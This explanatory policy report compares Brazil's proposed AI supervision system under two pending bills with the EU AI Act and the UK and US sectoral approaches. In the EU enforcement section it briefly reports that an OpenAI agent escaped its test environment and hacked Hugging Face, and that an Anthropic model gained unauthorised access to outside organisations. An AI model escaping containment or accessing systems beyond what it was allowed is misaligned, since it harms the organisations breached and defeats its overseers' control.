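# Brazil's proposed AI regulation system (SIA) compared with the EU, UK and US models

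## How the SIA would divide power among Brazil's regulators

Brazil's proposed National System for AI Regulation and Governance (SIA, from its initials in Portuguese) would supervise artificial intelligence mainly through existing regulators. A banking regulator would oversee AI in banks, and a health regulator would oversee AI in medical products. The National Data Protection Agency (ANPD) would coordinate them, write common rules and cover areas that have no sector regulator. Two bills in Congress propose the system: PL 2338/2023, a general AI law that the Senate passed in December 2024, and PL 6237/2025, a shorter bill that President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva sent in December 2025 to set up the institutions. The bills largely agree on how regulators should share the work but disagree about who should oversee them.

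Senator Rodrigo Pacheco's original 2023 text of PL 2338/2023 proposed a single central authority. By mid-2024 the Senate had replaced this with a network of regulators and a coordinator. A special committee approved the new version on 5 December 2024, unanimously according to Data Privacy Brasil's *The artificial intelligence legislation in Brazil*. The full Senate passed it on 10 December, with four senators recorded against, and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, on 17 March 2025. These dates are from the official log, Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023).

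The bill has been in the Chamber ever since. In June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, postponed a vote until he could reach an agreement with the Senate (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). The Chamber's rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, was still drafting his report then, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana e condiciona a alinhamento*. By July Congress had postponed the vote until after the October elections (Startupi, 2026, *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal*). At the start of October the bill had 37 other proposals attached to it (Senado Notícias, 2026, *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada*). In a column of 23 November, *Após agro, Bíblia e bala, Congresso ganha a bancada das big techs*, Leitão (2026) described the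 bill as stalled and blamed a group of deputies aligned with the large technology platforms. He wrote that they plan to delay the vote as long as possible and, if that fails, to strip the text of substance and leave the hard questions to later regulation. Ribeiro's report has not come to a vote, so the Senate's version of the SIA remains the one to consult. If Leitão is right about the fallback plan, the SIA's design matters more, because its members would write much of what Congress left out.

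### Why there are two bills

The second bill addresses a constitutional problem. Under Article 61 of Brazil's constitution, only the president can introduce bills that create federal bodies or reorganise the executive. If a senator introduces such a bill, the resulting law has a "defect of initiative" (*vício de iniciativa*), and the Supreme Court can strike it down even if the president has signed it. PL 2338/2023 runs that risk because it gives new duties to an executive agency and creates two advisory bodies.

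Lula's ministers wrote only that the executive should itself propose how to organise for regulating AI, in an explanatory memorandum that Marques Junior (2025) circulated with the bill at the Instituto dos Advogados Brasileiros, a lawyers' association. The bill, PL 6237/2025, covers only the institutions. It has no list of duties for companies, no starting list of high-risk uses and no penalties, and several of its articles refer to obligations "in this Law" that are not there. Without PL 2338/2023, or something like it, the regulators would have very little to enforce.

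Article numbers for the Senate text follow the consolidated draft in *Complementação de Voto*, which Gomes, the Senate's rapporteur, put forward on 3 December 2024. Two days later the committee also accepted amendment 157, which leaves the regulation of online content, and of AI that moderates or recommends it, to separate legislation. The plenary then changed only the wording of article 44.

### Who would stand at the top

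PL 2338/2023 would make the ANPD the "competent authority" and coordinator of the SIA, but article 4 rules out any hierarchy between it and the sectoral authorities, which each regulate a single field. Article 45 adds two advisory bodies. The Permanent Council for AI Regulatory Cooperation (CRIA) would be a forum where the ANPD works with the sectoral authorities and civil society, and the Committee of AI Experts and Scientists (CECIA) would give technical guidance.

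The government's bill, PL 6237/2025, would put a new body above all of them. The Brazilian Council for Artificial Intelligence (CBIA) would bring together the heads of up to five ministries and the head of the ANPD. Under article 2, it would approve strategic guidelines for AI regulation, set guidelines for coordinating the sectoral authorities, and require regulators to consider whether the high-risk list needs updating. The bill keeps CECIA but drops the Senate's standing forum for regulators, reusing its acronym, CRIA, for a committee of civil society and business representatives, including people affected by AI. In the Senate, Gomes had rejected an amendment giving business confederations seats in the SIA, arguing that the system exists to coordinate public bodies.

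| Power | PL 2338/2023 (Senate) | PL 6237/2025 (government) |
|---|---|---|
| Overall direction | ANPD coordinates, without hierarchy (arts. 4, 45) | CBIA sets guidelines for the ANPD and sectoral authorities (arts. 1, 2) |
| Binding general rules | ANPD, in collaboration with the others (art. 46) | ANPD, after non-binding consultation (art. 5) |
| Sector rules, inspections, sanctions | Sectoral authorities (art. 48) | Sectoral authorities (art. 8) |
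| Activities with no sector regulator | ANPD (arts. 46, 47) | ANPD (art. 6) |
| Audits | ANPD, in any sector (art. 49) | The regulator responsible for the activity (art. 8) |
| New high-risk uses | Sectoral authorities draw up lists, ANPD consolidates them (arts. 15, 16) | Sectoral authorities or the ANPD decide; the CBIA may also propose (art. 7) |
| Coordination agreements | ANPD with other members (art. 46) | ANPD with other members (art. 5) |
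| Joint investigations | High-risk systems (arts. 49, 51) | Any model or application (art. 10) |
| Penalties | Art. 50 | None |

### How the powers would work

The ANPD's binding rules would apply across the economy. Article 46 of PL 2338/2023 names three subjects for them: the information companies must publish about their use of AI, the procedure for an algorithmic impact assessment (a study of a system's effects on fundamental rights), and the reporting of serious incidents. A looser clause also lets the ANPD issue "general rules" on AI in support of the sectoral authorities. PL 6237/2025 lists the same three subjects only as examples, so the ANPD could also make rules on others. It also replaces collaboration with consultation. The ANPD would have to ask the other members for technical comments and publish its analysis of them, but it could reject every comment.

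Sectoral authorities would write the specific rules for their own fields, inspect companies and punish breaches. Both bills make those rules subject to the ANPD's general ones. But Article 16 of the Senate text also gives sectoral authorities precedence on "technical and specific aspects" of AI in their markets, and the line between a general rule and a technical one is easy to dispute. Article 25, for example, lets both the ANPD (paragraph 5) and the sectoral authority (paragraph 6) decide how often companies must update their impact assessments. PL 6237/2025 drops the precedence clause.

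The government's bill, PL 6237/2025, would move strategy from the ANPD to ministers, and some powers over individual cases to sectoral regulators. Article 49 of the Senate text would let the ANPD audit any high-risk system, including one in a bank or an electricity company, and article 12 would let it change a system's risk classification, working with the sectoral authorities. Article 8 of the government's bill would give both powers to whichever regulator is responsible for the activity, so the ANPD would hold them only where it is the residual regulator.

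Where no sectoral authority exists, the ANPD would have full power to regulate, inspect and punish under either bill. For cases that fall under more than one regulator, the ANPD and other regulators could voluntarily sign agreements on who does what or investigate jointly.

Article 14 of the Senate text lists twelve high-risk uses, among them hiring, student selection, medical diagnosis and border control. A new use must meet at least one of the eleven criteria in article 15, and it can be added only after public participation and a regulatory impact analysis. Sectoral authorities would draw up the detailed lists for their fields, with a transition period for companies, and the ANPD would publish the consolidated list. A company that thinks its system does not belong on the list could petition the sectoral authority. Gomes defended keeping the list open, arguing that a closed one would give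 a competitive advantage to companies whose equally risky uses Congress had failed to foresee.

PL 6237/2025 keeps most of this procedure but lets only the ANPD, the CBIA and the sectoral authorities start it, on their own initiative or at someone's request. It adds a non-binding consultation of the other members and cuts the criteria to seven. The criteria it removes include risk to freedom of expression, the democratic process and the integrity of information, which Gomes had kept despite a senator's request to delete it.

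Penalties appear only in the Senate text. The penalties in Article 50 range from a warning to a permanent shutdown of the system. Those in between include publication of the offence, a ban on using certain databases and exclusion from regulatory test schemes. Fines go up to R$50 million per infringement or, for private companies, 2 percent of the group's gross revenue in Brazil in the previous year. The text does not make clear which limit applies when the two differ. A company that used AI in a prohibited way would face at least a fine and would also have to suspend some or all of its activities. Public bodies are subject to every penalty except fines.

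### Three test cases

The executive would name the sectoral authorities by decree, and the central bank is the obvious choice for banking. If a bank used AI to score loan applicants, the central bank would write the specific rules, inspect the bank and impose sanctions. It is less certain that the strict rules would apply, because article 14 of the Senate text does not mention credit scoring. The article covers decisions on access to "essential" private services, and the central bank would have to decide whether a loan is one.

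The ANPD could also claim jurisdiction, because credit scoring uses personal data and both bills leave its existing powers over such data intact. One faulty model could therefore lead to an AI case at the central bank and a data protection case at the ANPD. Article 50 of the Senate text allows penalties under both the AI law and the data protection law. Gomes rejected an amendment against cumulative penalties for the same conduct, but a regulator would have to take into account any final penalty already imposed for the same act.

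A furniture manufacturer that screens job applicants with an AI tool would clearly be making high-risk use of AI, because Article 14 names recruitment and the filtering of candidates. The manufacturer has no sector regulator, so the ANPD would take the case as residual regulator under either bill. The labour ministry is the most likely alternative. The Senate text gives it only a role in writing guidelines to protect workers, but the executive could still add it to the list of sectoral authorities.

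It is unclear which regulator is responsible when a bank buys the same hiring tool. Under both bills, the ANPD's residual role depends on whether an "activity" has a sector regulator. The central bank is responsible if the activity is banking, but the ANPD is responsible if it is hiring. The first reading would give one product a different supervisor for each kind of customer, while the second would put a data protection agency in charge of personnel decisions inside banks. Neither bill specifies which reading applies, so a coordination agreement would probably have to.

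A general-purpose AI model, which can do many tasks and go into many products, is the hardest case. One developer might sell the same model to banks, hospitals and schools. Articles 29 to 33 of the Senate text put duties directly on the developer, who must assess the model's risks before release. If the model poses systemic risk, the developer must also document its tests and the remaining risks, publish a summary of the training data and give customers usable technical documentation. The ANPD could simplify these duties in collaboration with the other SIA members, and would approve codes of conduct. No article explicitly assigns enforcement of the duties. The ANPD is the natural enforcer, since selling AI models is not a regulated sector, but article 48 also gives sectoral authorities power over the "development" of AI within their fields.

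Article 8 of PL 6237/2025 would let every sectoral authority, and the ANPD as residual regulator, designate a general-purpose model as having "material relevance". Several regulators could designate the same model, or one could do so while the rest declined. The bill does not state what follows from designation. The EU, by contrast, puts general-purpose models under a single office.

The ANPD's residual power covers sectors that have no regulator, but not sectors whose regulator fails to act, so in some cases no authority would step in. For example, article 42 of the Senate text requires companies to report serious incidents to their sectoral authority, but only once that authority has set the deadline and defined what counts as serious. If it never does, companies in that sector have no duty to report under the article.

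### Objections to the design

Amendments 156 and 160, from Senators Carlos Portinho and Mecias de Jesus, would have deleted both provisions that make the ANPD the residual regulator, article 46(V) and article 47. The senators argued that the provisions duplicated each other and gave the ANPD too much power. Gomes replied that they filled a gap and took nothing from other regulators, and he reworded the text to say that the ANPD acts only where no sectoral authority exists. His argument is stronger on substance, because without those provisions the furniture manufacturer's hiring tool would have no AI regulator. The senators were right about the drafting, however, as the two provisions remain in the bill in nearly identical words. Their objection to concentrated power applies better to the ANPD's wider powers, such as auditing in any sector, than to its residual role. CGI.br, the committee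 that steers internet policy in Brazil, welcomed the decentralised design and the choice of the ANPD to coordinate it.

Ministers' influence is a problem specific to PL 6237/2025. The head of the ANPD could face five ministers in the CBIA, and the bill contains no voting rules. How much this matters depends on how binding the CBIA's guidelines are. Under article 2, the ANPD and the sectoral authorities are to "implement" them, but article 8 only requires regulators to take them into account. A duty to implement them would be hard to reconcile with the central bank's autonomy from ministries, which a 2021 law guarantees. In the bill's defence, the CBIA could not open a case, fine a company or classify a product, and elected governments normally set the direction of economic policy. The CBIA would also have to consult the regulators before approving guidelines, though it could ignore their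 answers. A minister could not use a formal CBIA decision to protect a favoured company, but might be able to secure lighter rules for a whole industry, since article 9 lets regulators waive obligations in line with CBIA guidelines.

The SIA has no reliable way to settle disputes between regulators. The Senate text mentions the federal administration's mediation and conciliation chamber in article 74, but lets the executive define its role and does not make its opinions binding. PL 6237/2025 omits the chamber and relies on the CBIA's guidelines, which could settle a recurring question such as who supervises hiring tools in banks. They would help less in a dispute over one company's system, where two regulators may already have issued conflicting orders. In slides for a committee of the Câmara dos Deputados in September 2025, Dora Kaufman listed the allocation of functions in the supervision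 chapter among the points to revise. The argument for loose coordination is that it preserves the regulators' legal independence, which a binding arbiter would reduce.

The most practical doubt is whether the ANPD has the capacity for its role. It became a regulatory agency only in 2025, and besides data protection it now has duties under a September 2025 law on protecting children online. The Senate text would add binding rules, audits, a public database of high-risk AI, a software library for labelling synthetic content and the supervision of every business that has no regulator of its own. Article 74 gives the executive two years to provide the necessary resources, but most of the supervision chapter takes effect on the day of publication. The duties on general-purpose models start after 180 days and the penalties only after 730. For about a year and a half, the ANPD would therefore oversee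 the developers of the most widely used models without being able to fine them under the new law, and possibly without the staff to check them. PL 6237/2025 contains no funding clause. The only promise of money for the ANPD is in the bill that began in the Senate, so it is open to the constitutional challenge that the government's bill was meant to avoid.

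## The SIA and the EU AI Act's two levels of supervision

The EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, also shares supervision among many regulators, but on two levels. The European Commission supervises general-purpose AI models through its AI Office. National authorities in the 27 member states supervise most of the systems companies build with AI, such as hiring tools and medical scanners. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act. It moved some of the national work to the AI Office and delayed the rules for high-risk uses. EU article numbers refer to the amended Act.

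### Who enforces the Act

Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the duties of companies that develop general-purpose models. The AI Office can demand documents (article 91), conduct its own evaluation of a model (article 92), and order the developer to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model (article 93).

For most other AI, article 70 requires each member state to name at least one market surveillance authority, which checks systems on the market and can order corrections or withdrawal. Article 74 divides this work among existing regulators (European Commission, *Article 74*). Financial supervisors check the high-risk systems that banks and insurers use in direct connection with their financial services. The authorities that already check regulated products, such as medical devices and toys, also check the high-risk AI inside them. In both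 cases, a government may choose a different authority if it ensures coordination. For high-risk AI in policing, migration and the courts, it must choose its data protection authority or a body with equivalent guarantees of independence. The EU therefore divides AI supervision among several regulators, as Brazil would under the SIA.

Three other bodies give advice. The European AI Board (articles 65 and 66) has one representative from each member state and coordinates national authorities, but it cannot overrule them. It is closer to the Senate's forum of regulators than to the ministerial CBIA. An advisory forum represents companies, civil society and researchers. Experts on the scientific panel must be independent of every AI provider, according to the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The panel resembles Brazil's proposed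 expert committee, CECIA, but it can also formally alert the AI Office to a dangerous model.

Article 77 also lets bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality authorities, obtain the documents that companies keep under the Act and, if these are not enough, ask for a technical test of a high-risk system. Since the Omnibus, they request the documents from the market surveillance authority, which must get them from the company if necessary. The nearest provision in PL 6237/2025 lets the ANPD accredit institutions to access data for audits and research, so an outside body would need the ANPD's approval first.

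The fines depend on both the breach and the supervisor. The maximum fines in the table come from Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* and the European Commission's *Article 101*.

| Who faces the fine | Who imposes it | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Developers of general-purpose models | Commission (art. 101) | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| Companies using AI in a prohibited way | National authorities or courts; AI Office for the systems it supervises (arts. 75c, 99) | €35 million or 7% |
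| Companies breaching most other duties | The same | €15 million or 3% |
| Companies giving regulators misleading information | The same | €7.5 million or 1% |

The higher figure applies to large companies, and the lower one generally to small and medium-sized firms. The percentage limit in Brazil's Senate text is based only on domestic revenue, so a global developer would risk far less in Brazil than in the EU.

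### When authorities disagree

Articles 79 to 81 set out what happens when one country acts against an AI system that others consider lawful. Suppose Spain's authority finds that a hiring tool is dangerous and breaks the Act. It orders the company to correct or withdraw the tool and gives it at most 15 working days to do so. If the company does not comply, the authority can ban the tool in Spain and must then notify the Commission and the other member states.

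They have three months to object, or 30 days if the case concerns a prohibited practice. If nobody objects, the Act treats the ban as justified and the other countries must take matching measures. If another country's authority objects, or the Commission believes the ban violates EU law, the Commission consults the Spanish authority and the company, and must decide within six months of the notification, or 60 days for a prohibited practice. If the Commission upholds the ban, every member state must restrict the tool; otherwise, Spain must lift the ban.

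Neither Brazilian bill gives anyone a comparable power to decide, but the EU procedure is for disputes between countries, which Brazil does not need to resolve. The SIA's disputes are likely to be between two regulators in the same country. For those, article 74 of the EU Act only requires governments to "facilitate coordination". If a German financial supervisor and a German telecommunications regulator disagreed over a bank's software, they would have to look to German law for an answer.

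### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The original Act let the AI Office supervise an AI system if the same company had developed both the system and its underlying model, as with many chatbots. Article 75 now gives the AI Office exclusive competence over these systems, including when the system and model come from different companies in the same group. The AI Office also gains exclusive competence over AI that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine, which the Commission already supervises under the Digital Services Act. The exceptions mostly preserve the powers of sector regulators. National authorities still supervise AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, along with systems that police, border authorities and financial institutions provide themselves.

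For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can now inspect a company's premises in the EU, copy its records and question its staff. It can make a company's promises legally binding and charge daily penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily income or turnover until the company complies. A national authority that suspects a breach can ask the AI Office to act. The AI Office must say within four months whether it will, and must give reasons if it refuses. The European Union justifies the transfer in the recitals by citing the reach of these systems and the need for coherent supervision.

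The Omnibus also postponed the rules for high-risk AI. They now apply to stand-alone uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, a year later than before. The Commission had proposed making the start date depend on whether technical standards were ready, but Parliament and the Council insisted on fixed dates, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

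Late standards and late national authorities both contributed to the delay. Governments had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities. The Omnibus confirms that some missed the deadline but does not identify or count them. Brazil could have a similar problem, because most of the Senate's supervision rules could take effect before the executive has named the sectoral authorities.

### How member states organise supervision

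Spain created a dedicated AI agency, AESIA, in 2023. This model is the closest to the single authority in Senator Pacheco's original bill, although under the Act financial supervisors still oversee financial AI by default. In the Netherlands, the data protection authority and the digital infrastructure inspectorate proposed in November 2024 that they jointly coordinate supervision, with other regulators covering their own sectors.

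Germany's draft implementing law gave the central role to the Bundesnetzagentur, which regulates telecommunications, energy and other networks, and left financial AI to the financial supervisor, BaFin. Ireland distributed supervision more widely, naming fifteen existing public bodies as authorities in September 2025 and planning a new national office to coordinate them.

The German plan divides power most like the SIA, because an existing agency would both coordinate the others and cover activities with no sector regulator. The Dutch proposal is closer to the SIA in choosing a data protection authority, but it splits the leading role between two bodies. Ireland relies on sector regulators as much as Brazil would, but its coordinator is a new office with no data protection cases to handle.

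### The three test cases in the EU

The rules for a bank that scores loan applicants would be clearer in the EU. Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes assessing people's creditworthiness, and article 74 makes the financial supervisor responsible. In Brazil, the central bank would first have to decide whether a loan is an essential service. In both places, the bank could face two cases over the same faulty model, since an EU data protection authority can still act under data protection law. Article 99 of the Act requires authorities to consider fines that others have already imposed for the same conduct, much as the Senate text does.

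The furniture manufacturer's hiring tool is high-risk under both systems. The Act does not name a specific regulator for employment, so each government chooses one, and under the German plan the Bundesnetzagentur would take the case. In Brazil it would go to the ANPD. If the tool comes from a company that also built the general-purpose model inside it, the EU's AI Office would supervise that company, while the national authority would still supervise the manufacturer as a user of the tool.

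When a bank buys the same hiring tool, the EU makes the financial supervisor responsible only if the AI is directly connected to the bank's financial services. Screening job applicants is not, so the case goes to the authority that oversees hiring tools at other employers. Brazil has no such rule, but it could settle the uncertainty by adding a similar one to either bill.

For a general-purpose model sold to banks, hospitals and schools, the AI Office supervises the developer's compliance, and national authorities supervise most products that other companies build with the model. If a national authority cannot finish an investigation because it lacks information about the model, article 75 lets it ask the AI Office to obtain that information. The SIA's regulators could sign an agreement to share information, but neither bill would give them this procedure.

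### One supervisor or many for general-purpose models

The EU also has a clearer test for the models that need the strictest supervision. Article 51 presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a measure of total computation. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting that threshold or learning that it will. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel. Article 55 requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to test it, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks.

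The Senate's PL 2338/2023 also attaches extra duties to systemic risk, but defines it without a numerical threshold. Data Privacy Brasil's *Contribuições à Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* (2025) quotes the definition, which refers to potential harm from general-purpose, generative systems with a significant impact on fundamental rights. PL 6237/2025 would let each Brazilian regulator designate models of "material relevance", but it sets no test for doing so.

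The main argument for a single supervisor is that a model's basic properties are the same wherever it is used. If a model can help someone write malicious software, it can do so whether it is used in a bank or a school. Testing for that requires specialists, who are scarce, and ten regulators would struggle to hire ten good teams. With a single supervisor, a developer would also have only one set of questions to answer. A company facing contradictory demands from health and banking regulators might have to maintain two versions of its model or stop selling to one of the sectors.

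The argument for Brazil's approach is that a model's importance can differ between sectors. A central bank might notice that most lenders rely on the same model, so that one failure would disrupt credit across the country, while a health regulator would have no reason to see this. Giving several regulators the power to act also provides some protection against inaction by one of them. In the EU, if the AI Office decides not to act against a model developer, a national authority cannot enforce the developer's model duties in its place. The ministers' memorandum that Marques Junior circulated gives a more practical reason for the overall design, which is that it would use existing sectoral authorities and create no new ones.

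These arguments support letting sector regulators identify important models and set rules for their use, but not letting them decide separately whether the model itself is safe. Congress could let any sector regulator request a designation and require the ANPD to decide by a deadline and give written reasons, much as the EU now handles requests from national authorities to the AI Office. The ANPD would need the technical staff to do this.

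### Enforcement since August 2026

*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, including the power to impose fines and restrict a model's availability. The duties had started a year earlier, so the EU also had a period of duties without fines, though a shorter one than in Brazil's Senate text.

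According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal information requests on 24 August. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, gave the date as 1 September and reported that more than 30 companies had received requests about safety, security and copyright.

On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. He also said "The AI Act is fully enforced" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). That was an overstatement, because most duties on high-risk systems do not start until December 2027 or later.

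The hardest case so far concerns OpenAI and Anthropic. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office judged the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient and sent formal requests, according to an October Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

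*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) notes that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. One likely difficulty is article 2(8), which excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market but does not exclude testing in real-world conditions. The requests still show a practical advantage of the EU design, because one office could question both developers about similar incidents without first agreeing with other regulators on who should do it. The steps reported by early December were requests for information, so the Commission's power to fine developers or recall models remains untested.

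### Adding new high-risk uses

In the EU, the Commission can add a use to Annex III through a delegated act, a type of secondary legislation. Under Article 7, the use must fall within one of the annex's eight existing areas, such as education or employment, and pose at least as great a risk as uses already listed. The Commission weighs eleven factors, including how many people the system affects and whether they can reverse its decisions. Parliament or the Council then has three months, extendable by another three, to block the change.

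Brazil's regulators would have more freedom to add new uses. Under the Senate text, a new use needs to meet only one of eleven criteria, and neither bill confines additions to a fixed set of areas. The central bank could propose a new use in banking without waiting for a decision that covers the whole economy. Democratic control would be weaker, because Brazil's constitution lets Congress suspend executive rules only if they exceed the powers a law has delegated, while EU legislators can object for any reason. Brazil's requirements for public participation and a regulatory impact analysis partly make up for this, because a regulator must defend its choice before the rule takes effect.

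The EU method produces one list for 27 countries, but it could be slow to respond to a danger in one sector, and adding a use outside the eight areas requires a new law. Brazil's method could respond sooner if a regulator is alert. It could also leave similar uses under different rules, because one sectoral authority might add a use while another declined to act, and the ANPD could not add it in the second authority's place.

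### Independence

Article 70 requires national authorities in the EU to act "independently, impartially and without bias". Governments must also give them enough money and staff, and report to the Commission every two years on whether those resources are adequate. The standard is stricter for policing, migration and the courts, where the supervisor must be free from outside influence and may not take instructions from anyone.

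The AI Office does not meet that stricter standard, because it is part of the Commission, which also negotiates trade and promotes European industry. Companies can challenge its fines before the Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase them. The Act requires "adequate resources" for the AI Office but leaves the amount to the normal EU budget process.

PL 6237/2025 has no general equivalent of the independence requirement in article 70. The only SIA members it expressly requires to be independent are CECIA's experts, who must be independent of the industries the system regulates. The independence of the ANPD and the sectoral authorities would depend on the laws that created them. This matters little for the central bank, whose autonomy already has a legal basis, but more if the executive names a ministry as a sectoral authority. For example, a labour ministry in charge of hiring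 tools might have to investigate how other ministries recruit staff.

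## The SIA and the sectoral approaches of the UK and the US

Under a sectoral approach, regulators apply their existing powers to AI, and no general AI statute gives them new ones. For example, a medical regulator checks diagnostic software because the software is a medical device, and a data protection regulator investigates a chatbot because the chatbot handles personal data. The UK and US federal agencies regulate AI this way, although several US states have passed laws aimed at the largest AI developers.

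Brazil currently has a sectoral approach, while the bills are pending in Congress. *AI laws and regulation in Brazil*, a guide by the law firm CMS, lists the central bank, the securities commission, the health agency ANVISA and the telecommunications agency ANATEL among the bodies whose existing rules can apply to AI. The SIA would be only partly sectoral, because it would keep these regulators but add binding general rules, a residual regulator and, under PL 2338/2023, common duties. The UK and US give some idea of what Brazil could expect without those additions.

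### The UK's principles and regulators

In a March 2023 white paper, the UK government set out five principles for AI: safety and security, transparency, fairness, accountability, and the ability to challenge harmful decisions. It asked regulators to apply them in their own fields but did not put the principles into law, so a company can be punished only for breaking laws that regulators already enforce. The government expected to later require regulators to have "due regard" to the principles, but it did not introduce that requirement.

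| Regulator | Field | Main powers that reach AI |
|---|---|---|
| Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) | Personal data, in any industry | Investigates how companies train and use AI on personal data |
| Ofcom | Communications and online safety | Enforces safety duties on social platforms, search engines and pornography sites |
| Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) | Competition and consumer protection | Acts against abuse of market power and misleading claims |
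| Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) | Financial services | Holds firms and their senior managers responsible for the AI they use |
| Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) | Medicines and medical devices | Enforces safety rules for software that counts as a medical device |

These regulators' powers over AI depend on laws that Parliament mostly wrote for other purposes. Andrew Breeze of Ofcom gave an example in February 2026, in evidence published as the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2026). Ofcom was investigating the social platform X over its chatbot, Grok, under the Online Safety Act, which covers social platforms. But he said that some other chatbots and image generators do not fall squarely within the Act.

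The CMA, FCA, ICO and Ofcom coordinate through the voluntary Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum. They can run joint projects there, but the forum cannot bind its members, assign a case to one of them or take on a case that no regulator covers. Neither the MHRA nor the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), which enforces discrimination law, is a member.

The government's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, tests advanced models but is not a regulator. It relies on developers' cooperation. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) warned in November that this guarantees neither access to a model before release nor any action if the institute and the developer disagree about its safety. The committee listed ten gaps, including the lack of mandatory incident reporting and of any power to halt a model's deployment.

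### Plans for a UK bill

In July 2024 the UK government promised legislation for developers of the most powerful models, but it has not introduced a bill. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (Joint Committee on Human Rights, 2026), published in September, called the existing law "patchy and confused" and asked for an AI bill and a new regulator. According to *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026), the proposed bill would set stricter duties for riskier systems and ban some uses, including inferring people's emotions. High-risk systems would need approval before anyone could supply or use them. That goes further than Brazil's Senate text, under which companies would assess their own systems.

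The government's reply on 20 November emphasised the role of existing specialist regulators. Ten days later Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that international principles should come before a national bill, and the government has set no timetable for one. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports both statements. Burnham wants the G20 countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists the compact's four aims, which include prompt incident reporting and checks by independent experts.

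An international agreement would suit the UK in one respect, since most leading AI developers are based in the US or China, but waiting for one could delay domestic law indefinitely. Hours before Burnham proposed global principles at the United Nations in September, President Trump told the same meeting that he would resist attempts to rein in AI, according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. An agreement on the most advanced models would also do little for someone rejected by a hiring tool.

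### Old powers in the US

US federal agencies differ widely in their power to regulate AI. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has some of the strongest powers, because software that diagnoses or treats disease can count as a medical device. Companies generally need its permission before selling riskier devices. In 2022 Congress let the FDA approve planned changes to a device in advance, so a company can update its software within agreed limits without applying again.

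The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) covers most of the economy but usually acts after the fact. Its main power is over "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers about something that matters to them. It is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits.

In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had used these powers to subpoena Anthropic and OpenAI. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, 2026, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands (Axios, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

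The investigation shows that an old law can be applied to a new technology quickly, but also that such a law leaves gaps. The EU's AI Office can ask whether a developer tested its model properly, because the AI Act requires testing. The FTC has to connect poor testing to a misleading claim or to consumer harm, so a developer that promised little would be harder to accuse of deception. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first breach of this law. It usually obtains an order, and can seek fines if the company violates that order.

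### State laws and federal pre-emption

States have added duties that federal law lacks. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027, and from 2028 it will require annual independent audits, which no other state does (Morrison Foerster, 2026, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). These laws regulate developers whatever industry their customers are in, so they are not sectoral.

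The Trump administration has spent a year trying to override, or pre-empt, state AI laws. An executive order in December 2025 set up a task force to challenge them in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states. In July 2026 the FTC sought comments on a policy statement under which federal law would override laws like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. But none of these measures is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out, and the state laws still stand. EPIC, a privacy group, argues that neither the president nor the FTC has the authority to pre-empt them.

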